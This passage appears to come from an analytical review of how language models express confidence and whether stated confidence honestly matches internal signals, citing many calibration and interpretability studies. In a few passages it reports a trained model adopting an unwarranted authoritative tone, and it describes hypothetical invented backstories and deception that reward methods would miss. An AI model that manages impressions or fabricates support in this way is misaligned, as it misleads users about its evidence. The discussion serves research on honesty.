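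Showing more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same eight AI answers to medical questions, four of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it as a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a source link | Answered correctly |
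|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

A display meant to encourage caution can have the opposite effect. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them check sources less often. Neither display made their answers reliably more accurate. The word highlights used token probabilities and the other displays used stated confidence, so some of the differences between displays may come from the signal instead of the format.

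Some of a listener's overconfidence may have little to do with how the model words its answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who could consult an AI with people who couldn't. Those with access were less willing to suspend judgment and more confident in their answers, but about 18 percentage points less accurate. If we judged a model by its listeners' beliefs, we would hold it responsible for this effect too, unless we first measured how confident people become regardless of wording.

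### How people and models read probability words

The difference between Ada and Ben is realistic. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher values. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The upward shift seemed about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

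A model that used "possible" to convey 37%, the human average, would misinform most of its readers, because in earlier studies some people took the word to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%.

The average probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" also add up to about 85% instead of 100%. If readers applied these values consistently, "It's unlikely that it opened in any year but 1931" would leave them about 15 percentage points more confident in 1931 than "It's likely that it opened in 1931". The two sentences seem to make the same claim, so a speaker who cares what the listener believes has to choose between them carefully.

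Researchers can inform that choice by collecting data on how people interpret hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) released a large set of hedged statements that people had rated for confidence, along with a small model that converts hedges into confidence scores.

To meet the internal target, we also need to know how confident a model is when it uses a given hedge. Liu and Cohan measured this as the model's average sampling consistency for each hedge, which they call "marker internal confidence", but this average changes with the questions. Across question sets, the standard deviation of a typical hedge's average was 18% of its mean for GPT-5 and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. If "I think" averaged 0.70 overall, its standard deviation would be about 0.13 for GPT-5 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

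The variation is partly systematic. In most of the 13 models, the average consistency behind a hedge tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations usually between 0.5 and 0.7. "I think" therefore tends to come with more internal confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. A reader who learned what "I think" meant from a model's answers about famous cathedrals would probably overestimate the model's confidence when it used the same phrase about obscure bridges.

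### Training with a listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built listeners into training in 2024. In their method, LACIE, a speaker model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so that it must judge by the wording, and estimates whether to accept it. The method then ranks the outcomes:

1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it.
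2. The answer is right and the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong and the listener accepts it.

Training teaches the speaker to produce replies with better outcomes. It rewards the speaker as much for sounding unsure about a wrong answer as for sounding sure about a right one.

Training raised the listener model's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. It also helped people reject wrong answers. Five annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 from the trained model, while the number of right answers they accepted went from 31 to 30. The test was small, with fewer than 80 answers per model, and it left out questions whose answers the annotators knew. The trained model also declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%.

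LACIE's listener only accepts or rejects, whereas Band and colleagues train for the listener's exact probability. They first sample many replies to a prompt and have another model summarize them in a paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appear more often. Llama 2 7B learns to write such paragraphs, so at this stage its stated confidence reflects sampling consistency. Next, a simulated reader uses the paragraph to answer a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer $y$:

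$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 1931 is right 60% of the time and 1933 is right the rest of the time, and Ada and Ben each give their remaining probability to 1933. The average reward is then −0.67 with Ada's reading of "probably" and −0.78 with Ben's. Training with a reader like Ada would not push the model to change the word, while training with a reader like Ben should teach it to use a weaker one.

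Human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of models trained only to be factually correct, without losing accuracy. For simulated readers, the improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies. However, the experimenters told readers to ignore anything they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the model.

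In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to account for disagreement among readers by describing each hedge with both the average and the spread of the probabilities readers give it. Their system estimates the confidence of a reply from its wording, its token probabilities or agreement among samples, then corrects that estimate using past accuracy. It looks up hedges that would convey the corrected confidence to readers and has a language model rewrite the reply with them. The model that wrote the original answer needs no further training.

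Yeh and colleagues reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar question sets. They also measured how surprised readers should be when they learn the truth, and reduced this surprise score by up to 66%. The score penalizes a wrong impression more heavily when readers agree on it. They call this second measure faithfulness, although it compares readers' beliefs with the truth and not with an internal signal.

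Their correction changes the average reading but not how much readers agree. Ada and Ben hear "probably" as 0.7 on average. If the system replaced it with a hedge that averaged 0.6, and they disagreed about as much as before, one might hear the new hedge as about 0.5 and the other as about 0.7. Neither would hear the correct value of 0.6, even though their average would match it.

The readers in these tests were three small language models, which Yeh and colleagues checked against human ratings. A system like this can still choose misleading words if its simulated readers interpret them differently from people. For example, if the simulated readers took "possible" to mean 51%, the system might use it to convey an even chance, but people would on average take it to mean 37%.

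### Honesty as cooperation

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue for a broader standard than treating the listener's belief as a number to match. An act is honest toward someone, in their view, to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means following the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative speakers: be informative enough, say only what you believe and have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. A speaker can follow these rules more or less well, so honesty comes in degrees. By this standard, Athanasius was less dishonest than a liar would have been, but more dishonest than someone who answered the question fully.

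They add a rule they call Consideration. For example, Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes it won't rain, but knows she is sometimes wrong. Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in rain. If she has reason to think he wouldn't want to rely on evidence like hers for such a decision, she shouldn't tell him without a hedge that it won't rain. If he were only deciding whether to take an umbrella, she could.

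Norma's credence is the same in both cases, so a rule that matched words to credence alone would not distinguish them. Saying "I'm 90% sure" would let Bob weigh the risk himself, if the number was right. Consideration therefore matters most for plain assertions and vague hedges, where the speaker has partly decided for the listener how much doubt is worth mentioning.

On this account, honesty also depends on the listener. For example, Moritz tells Bella and Kin to meet at 16:15, knowing that Bella is always 15 minutes late and that Kin will understand he means 16:30. The same statement is honest toward Kin but dishonest toward Bella, because it misleads only her.

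Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use their account to answer Evans and colleagues' objections to honesty as a standard. They count a negligent falsehood as dishonest because it gives listeners reason for distrust. They compare strategic delusion to a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the Earth is flat, so that he can sincerely say so and infiltrate a flat-earth society. His statement is honest on its own, but it is part of a dishonest plan. This reply works for a system that plans its own delusion, but it is less convincing when training instills the false belief, because the system may never have had a plan.

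The account has two further limits for AI. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues apply honesty only to systems that we can appropriately treat as persons, and they would judge a mere tool by its reliability. The standard also depends on the speaker's role. A casual "probably" might suit a friend's guess about a bridge's age but not an engineer's report on it. A chatbot's role is unclear because it acts as a friend, a doctor and a research assistant in turn.

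### Careless and skeptical listeners

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge honesty by the reasons a speaker's words give the listener, as a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would see them. Suppose Ben skims the reply, misses "probably" and becomes certain of 1931. If honesty depended on what he actually believes, his carelessness would make a careful speaker dishonest. On their test, the hedge still gave him a reason for caution. Van Elswyk's account of hedged testimony likewise entitles a hearer to no more than the speaker signaled.

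Speakers aren't responsible for freak misreadings, but they shouldn't be excused for predictable ones. A developer who knows that long explanations make people overconfident can't blame each reader for carelessness. For widely used models, a reasonable standard would be what the intended audience can be expected to infer, including its common mistakes. This standard may need to differ between groups. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that when an AI declined to answer some questions, the effect on people's acceptance of its other advice depended on whether they saw themselves as experts.

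A skeptical listener creates the opposite problem. If Ada takes every "90%" from an AI to mean 60%, a model that is right 60% of the time can meet the accuracy target by telling her "90%". Her belief is correct, but only because the model's exaggeration cancels her distrust. Anyone who took the number at face value would be badly misled. Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false would forbid the exaggeration, at least if the model knew the right number.

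### Managing impressions

The same problem arises when a model learns to give listeners the right beliefs by any means that work. After LACIE training, Mistral 7B hedged more on wrong answers, as intended, but it also added more detail and sometimes took an authoritative tone when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly, claimed 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale. The tone may have encouraged listeners to accept the correct answer, but it gave them no evidence for it.

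An invented backstory would be worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it writes "I remember crossing the bridge on its anniversary, so it was 1931", and readers end up 90% sure of the date. Their confidence is calibrated, but the model has no such memory. A training method that scores only the reader's belief about the date would not penalize the lie.

Calibrated listeners can still be victims of a larger deception. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Melanie, who is helpful and truthful to someone because she plans to steal their money later. Each truthful statement gives the victim some reason to trust her, but her plan is a stronger reason not to. Testing the victim's beliefs about those statements would not reveal the deception, because the victim's false belief is about Melanie herself.

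## Which internal signal could count as the model's confidence

Anyone who says that honest confidence must match the model's own uncertainty has to pick one internal signal and explain why it counts as the model's credence. For the reply about the bridge, the candidate signals ranged from 0.55 to 0.88.

Many researchers write as if models had credences, and Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that most of them mean it literally. Lin, Hilton and Evans, for instance, worry that a model's calibrated answers might be imitation, which makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to misrepresent. An engineer who wanted only calibrated numbers wouldn't need them to reflect anything inside the model. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have them,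 they add, the usual ways of measuring them may give wrong answers.

### What a credence has to do

Philosophers have usually worked out people's credences from their choices, such as the bets they accept. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that this is hard with a language model, which can't receive a payout and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number in the network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely. The representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to work out what to write, though it can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

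Evans and colleagues suggest two similar tests. The beliefs we ascribe to a system should predict what it does when it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behavior. The second test rules out statistics that predict behavior without helping to cause it.

For a signal to serve as a standard of honesty, the model must also be able to use it when it speaks. Otherwise, a mismatch between the signal and the model's words would be no more a misreport than a person's failure to state their blood pressure.

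| Criterion | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|
| Guides action | Change the signal and see whether the model acts differently |
| Responds to evidence | Give the model evidence for or against its answer and see whether the signal moves |
| Coherent across phrasings | Reword the question, or ask about a rival answer, and see whether the values fit together |
| Available in speech | Change the signal and see whether stated confidence changes |

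A person can respond to evidence and still be wrong. For example, someone who trusts a misdated plaque has a real credence in the wrong year. Most of the relevant experiments measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which is only an indirect sign that the signal reflects the evidence the model has.

### Token confidence

Token confidence has the most direct link to what a model writes, because the model uses token probabilities to choose each token. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined whether it also guides the choice to answer or abstain. Four models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. The experimenters recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it using other questions with known answers. The models were then given the same questions with an option to abstain.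 GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and more often where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times the effect on abstention that the question's difficulty or subject matter had.

To test for causation, the experimenters steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a fixed pattern to its hidden states as it answered. They computed the pattern by comparing trials on which the model was more and less confident, ranking the trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to abstain. But because the ranking used the probability of abstaining, the pattern may also have contained a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence.

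However, the values didn't work quite like credences. In the last phase, the models had to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. A speaker with a credence of 0.8 should keep answering until the threshold passes 80%. But when GPT-4o's token confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Gemma did the same at 54%, though it followed the thresholds only after the researchers reworded the instructions. In all four models, the raw probabilities predicted abstention less well than the rescaled ones, so the version of token confidence that best fits the models' behavior is one that researchers produced with an answer key.

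Keeling and Street raise the more basic difficulty that a token probability concerns which token comes next in a text, not when the bridge opened. It comes close to a credence about the opening date when the model must choose between numbered options. In ordinary writing, though, "1931" can be a likely continuation for reasons that have little to do with the bridge.

### Sampling consistency

Some philosophers and economists treat a credence as a pattern in what an agent would choose, without requiring a mental state behind it. That approach favors sampling consistency. A chat model mostly answers questions, so the share of attempts on which it would answer "1931" looks like a natural measure of its commitment to that year. The shares for 1931, 1933 and every other answer also always add up to 1, as probabilities should.

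Credences don't normally show up as variation between answers. A historian with a credence of 0.6 in 1931 and 0.4 in 1933 would give 1931 as her best guess every time, not 60% of the time. Her consistency would show only that she thought 1931 was the most likely year. Variation can also occur without any credence, as when a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time.

Consistency also fails the second test of Evans and colleagues. It summarizes many runs, so it can't cause anything that happens in one of them. The probabilities from which each run samples its words can affect that run, but these are the token probabilities again.

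### P(True)

P(True) at least concerns the truth of the answer, since that is what the prompt asks about. There is also evidence that such judgments guide what a model does next. In the main experiment of *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. The judgment was a yes-or-no version of P(True), without the probability. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect, compared with 27% of those it had judged correct. Some of that difference may come from Gemma staying consistent with the judgment it had just written.

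The verdicts also depended on the content of the answers. When the experimenters substituted wrong answers that Gemma had not written, it was better at distinguishing the less plausible ones from correct answers.

The main weakness of P(True) is a strong bias toward "yes". Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and the bias was smaller for answers it had not written. A high P(True) may therefore partly reflect the model's tendency to agree with what it has already said. Separate P(True) values can also be inconsistent. A model could give 0.88 for 1931 and, in another conversation, 0.40 for 1933, which add up to more than 1 even though the bridge can't have opened in both years.

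P(True) is also available only when someone asks the model whether its answer is true. A model that writes "1931. I'm 90% sure" in one reply has not answered that question. But the model may already have evaluated its answer before being asked. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's hidden states just after a wrong answer, before the request to check it, predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 whether Gemma would reject the answer. The best combination of stated and token confidence reached 0.72.

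### Correctness probes

Because a probe can be the best guide to whether an answer is right, one could argue that the model "knew" it was probably wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026) make this argument in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted a model to solve a problem and trained a probe to predict the share of 50 attempts that would succeed. They then used a prompt that asked the model only to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, and trained a second probe to predict the rating. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

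Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

That figure alone doesn't show that accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, and two quantities can rise together even when their axes are perpendicular, as height and weight do on a graph. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each quantity. The accuracy directions explained at most about 6% of the variance in stated confidence, and removing all ten left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Stated confidence in these models therefore depended little on the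 information that best predicted accuracy.

Miao and Ungar call overconfident statements "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They corrected the statements by using the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the model's stated confidence on each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error of Mistral 7B from 0.35 to 0.03. But the researchers' own probe and steering carried the information from the hidden states to the output, so the result doesn't show that the model had a belief about how likely it was to be right.

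The comparison is also limited because the two main probes used hidden states from different prompts, and the rating was a forecast about solving a problem rather than confidence in a particular answer. The relation between accuracy and confidence also changed with the task. Miao and Ungar derived a direction for each by comparing average hidden states at high and low values. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply.

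The signal that a correctness probe detects doesn't seem to guide the model's decision to answer. *Causal Evidence* also trained a correctness probe on Gemma 3 27B and controlled for the model's stated and token confidence. The probe's remaining information about correctness predicted abstention at about chance (AUROC 0.51).

### Stated confidence and the state behind it

The internal state that produces a statement is a better candidate for the model's confidence than the confidence the statement expresses, because the two can differ. If stated confidence were the model's actual confidence, every statement would match it and overclaiming would be impossible.

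Kumaran and colleagues looked for this state in Gemma 3 27B while studying how models compute stated confidence. The prompt contained a question, then the model's earlier answer, then a request to rate its confidence. The model might have computed the rating only when it reached the request, or it might have already evaluated the answer and stored the result. Because the model processes text in order, its hidden state at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request that follows.

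The interventions suggested that stated confidence draws on a stored evaluation. Steering the hidden state at the line break raised or lowered stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. Replacing the hidden states for the answer with averages from other questions reduced stated confidence to the lowest category, and restoring the original state at the line break brought part of it back. Moving the state at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one also lowered stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed.

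The researchers then cut connections inside the model. When they blocked the position that produces the rating from using the question and answer directly, the output changed about 10% of the time, no more than in a control. In a version with a short prompt, cutting that position off from the line break changed the output about 21% of the time.

This stored evaluation differs from token confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while hidden states at the line break explained 38%. Steering the model where it starts its answer had no effect on the rating, but changing the state after the answer changes the model's stated confidence. That state therefore meets the last criterion better than any other candidate.

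Stated confidence also plausibly guides the model's actions. In *Causal Evidence*, it helped predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for token confidence, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence).

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well confidence predicts a model's commitment to an answer and the answer's correctness. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token confidence showed no reliable difference between the two.

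A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could account for. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

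Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Probes trained on its hidden states just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probe directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01. Both probes used the same hidden states, so a difference between prompts can't explain this result, though it might explain Miao and Ungar's.

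Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses a readiness to commit to the answer. Someone who thinks it expresses a credence could accept the results and still disagree, because people's credences also predict their actions better than they predict the truth. A historian who is sure of a wrong date will print it, and she is no less sure because the date is wrong. Kumaran concedes that a signal can count as confidence without being well calibrated.

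Raising the stakes would help show whether a model's confidence ratings reflect credence or caution. The historian would be less ready to print a date if she could lose her job for getting it wrong, but her credence in it should stay the same. Kumaran's models rated their confidence before they knew about the later decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ratings would have changed with the stakes. If they fell whenever the consequences of error became more serious, they would look less like credences and more like caution.

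### One credence, several or none

One possible conclusion is that the model has a single real credence, which the usual measures capture imperfectly. *Causal Evidence* comes close to this view. Hidden states just before Gemma's answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token confidence. Adding either measure to the hidden states did little to improve predictions of the other. *Causal Evidence* infers that both measures partially reflect a richer internal representation. But a hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so it could contain two separate estimates.

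The state after the answer provides better support, because it affects more than stated confidence. After Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues disrupted Gemma's information about its answer, restoring this state helped the model detect its errors again. The clearest evidence for a single credence would be an internal quantity that changed the model's stated confidence and its behavior together. Lowering this quantity from 0.9 to 0.6 should make the model say "60%", withhold the answer more often and revise it more readily. Showing the model a record that dates the bridge to 1933 should also lower this quantity.

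Kumaran's results suggest instead that different signals serve different purposes, with token confidence closer to the evidence for an answer and stated confidence closer to the decision to stand by it. To support this, researchers would need to change the model's readiness to commit without changing its estimate of correctness, and then do the reverse. Kumaran has partly done the first. In Gemma 4, steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token confidence changed how often the model abstained. But steering along the part specific to token confidence also changed abstention, so the two roles are not cleanly separate.

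A philosophical argument also counts against calling both signals credences. Suppose a model used 0.9 as its credence that the bridge opened in 1931 when buying bets, and 0.6 when selling them. It would pay £0.90 for a ticket worth £1 if that date is right, then sell the same ticket for £0.60, and lose £0.30 whatever the date. Frank Ramsey and later decision theorists treated avoiding such certain losses as part of what makes degrees of belief coherent. It may be better to say that the model has one credence and a separate readiness to commit. A user who asks how sure the model is about the bridge presumably wants the credence.

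The third conclusion is that the model has no single credence to be honest about. Keeling and Street leave this possibility open. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no representation meets their requirements, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. Evidence for this conclusion would be signals that keep diverging as the task or wording changes, with no internal quantity that reliably affects them all. The switch from +0.26 to −0.63 in Miao and Ungar's experiment is a result of this kind, though it comes from small models. So are the correlations of only 0.32 to 0.43 between stated and token confidence in *Causal Evidence*, although two noisy measurements of one credence could also correlate that weakly.

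Because signals can meet the criteria to different degrees, the answer may also vary between models and between subjects. A model might have a stable credence about the capital of France, where every signal agrees, but nothing that could be called a credence about when a small bridge opened. "I'm 90% sure" could then be a sincere report about the capital but not about the bridge.

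## How the honesty verdict changes with the signal and the way it is measured

Suppose the model in the bridge example had expressed less confidence and written, "It opened in 1931. I'm 70% sure." Suppose it had also added a long explanation that left a reader thinking the date was 80% likely to be right. The table compares the 70% and the 80% with each measure of the model's confidence and with its accuracy. All the values are invented, and a difference of up to 5 percentage points counts as a match.

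| Measure | Value | Verdict on the stated 0.70 | Verdict on the reader's 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the question alone | 0.15 | Overclaims by 0.55 | Too high by 0.65 |
| Token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | Matches | Too high by 0.07 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.60 | Overclaims by 0.10 | Too high by 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.88 | Underclaims by 0.18 | Too low by 0.08 |
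| Probe | 0.55 | Overclaims by 0.15 | Too high by 0.25 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | 0.60 | Too high by 0.10 | Too high by 0.20 |

Each verdict comes from subtracting the measure from the stated confidence or the reader's estimate. For P(True), 0.70 − 0.88 = −0.18, so the reply understates the model's confidence. The verdict in the accuracy row is worded "too high" because accuracy isn't a state of the model that its words could misreport.

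The same sentence overclaims, underclaims or matches depending on which row it is compared with. With a tolerance of 10 points, the stated 70% would also match sampling consistency and accuracy. The first two rows differ by 58 points even though they use the same signal for the same answer. Kim and Kang measured a difference of about that size in real models.

### The text before the answer

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so anyone who measures token confidence has to choose that text. Published studies have made different choices. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods, from 12 studies, for comparing stated confidence with a signal based on probabilities or repeated sampling. Only 11 of the methods fully specified the context for obtaining that signal. Six of those used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

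To find out how much this choice matters, the researchers tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark for right or wrong fixed while they computed the answer's token confidence after different texts. One text was just the question and the word "Answer:". Another was the original prompt followed by "Guess:", the position where the model had produced the answer.

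| Average over 20 settings | Stated confidence | Token confidence, question alone | Token confidence, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Between 0.81 and 0.91 | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

The models stated an average confidence of 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones, so the overall mean lies between those values. Stated confidence exceeds token confidence in both contexts, but by 66 to 76 points when token confidence is measured after the question alone and by only 8 to 18 points when it is measured in the original prompt. The first gap suggests gross exaggeration and the second a modest overstatement, although the models' answers and stated confidence are the same in both cases.

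The context also changes which signal looks better. Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence measured after the question alone, but worse than token confidence measured in the original prompt. The better signal by AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only those where the statistical intervals supported the ranking in both contexts. It also changed in 8 settings by ECE.

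The average ECE of token confidence is almost the same in both contexts. Mean token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the question alone, but above accuracy in all 20 in the original prompt. The errors were similar in size but usually in opposite directions, so reporting only the average ECE would miss the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence.

Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so its rise from 0.568 to 0.757 means the context changed how the answers ranked. Kim and Kang also recalibrated the scores with a fitted function that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed at that score. In all 20 settings, the Brier score was worse when the function was fitted in the other context than when it was fitted in the same context as the scores.

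Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. With "Answer:" in the same position, adding this instruction raised mean token confidence from 0.185 to 0.562. Also asking for a probability barely affected how the scores ranked the answers. The instruction plausibly matters because a chat model often answers a plain question with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a bare "1931". If so, part of the gap between a stated 70% and a token confidence of 0.15 reflects uncertainty about the form of the reply, which the 70% doesn't describe.

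Measuring token confidence under the original prompt also introduces a bias, toward the answer generated with that prompt. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using a different prompt. Where the two answers differed, the original answer had 0.318 more token confidence on average when both were scored under the original prompt. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an answer tends to score well under the prompt used to generate it.

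Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that the choice should depend on how the score will be used. For a verdict on honesty, it is better to measure token confidence after the prompt that produced the reply than after the question alone, because the model gave both its answer and its confidence in response to that prompt.

Repeating the measurement in a second context can show whether a result depends on the first. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), two models reported less belief in answers flagged as deceptive than in other answers, even in a new conversation without the original instructions.

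The context matters less when a model picks a lettered option. There, it moved the ECE comparison by less than 6 points for four of the five models, but by 15 and 34 points on two question sets for Qwen3.5 9B. With free-text answers, a larger model doesn't seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

### Asking for confidence in different ways

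A model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models about 100 trivia questions, then asked again for their confidence in the same answers, using reworded prompts that meant the same thing. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones very well for both models, with AUROCs of about 0.95. If an application showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the new wording would have reversed 4% to 9% of its decisions.

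The wording of the answer also affects measured confidence. Kim and Kang gave their models trivia answers to rate and varied only which accepted form of the correct answer they supplied. Confidence was 15 points higher on average for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative on its list, when the two differed.

Ghosh and colleagues found much larger inconsistencies in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They put 3,000 factual and mathematical questions to each model and asked for its confidence in three ways:

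- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Two formats counted as measuring the same thing if their rank correlation was at least 0.60, a threshold set before the experiment. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer.

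The last of these correlations is especially hard to reconcile with reading the numbers as credences. If a model's credence in its answer is $p$, answering earns an expected $p - 2(1-p)$ points. The expected score is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer, with an expected gain of 0.7 points. The Qwen models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but when wrong answers lost points, they passed in 26.8% of those cases.

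The passes are better evidence that these models don't act on their stated "90" than that their real credence is below 2/3. If each pass reflected the model's credence, that credence would be at most 2/3, and the model would be overstating it by at least 23 percentage points. But small models may weigh the points incorrectly or pass for reasons unrelated to their confidence.

### Different kinds of agreement

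After choosing a signal and a prompt, researchers still have to decide what counts as agreement between stated confidence and the signal. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with probes trained to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. Across all the test questions, the correlation was only 0.086. After they recalibrated both scores separately for each combination of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83.

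The higher figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the combinations. Suppose a model gets 80% of one set of questions right and 20% of another, and neither its stated confidence nor the probe distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within either set. Recalibration gives every answer in the easy set a score of 0.8 on both measures, and every answer in the hard set 0.2. The two measures now correlate perfectly, although the model hasn't become any better at reporting what the probe detects.

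Averages can mislead in the same way even without recalibration. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and token confidence in 30 open models. Averaged over all the questions for each combination of model, task and prompt, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual questions, the correlation was only 0.135 on average. A verdict on a single reply requires the two measures to agree on individual questions.

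Correlation also can't detect a constant exaggeration. A model that always states 20 points more than its token confidence has a perfect correlation with it and overclaims every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between stated and token confidence, and the calibration of stated confidence against correct answers. They compared models trained to follow instructions with the base models they came from:

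| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with token confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction tuning appears to improve agreement by the first measure, although the difference was not quite statistically significant, and worsens it by the other two. The distance is the most relevant measure for judging whether a model overclaims, but only if it is signed. An unsigned distance, like the faithfulness score, does not distinguish overstatement from understatement.

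### Calibration and resolution in the Qwen audit

Even when accuracy is the standard, different metrics can favor different signals. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among samples but had a worse Brier score. Splitting the score into its three parts explains why. If $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy and the other symbols are as in the formula for ECE, then

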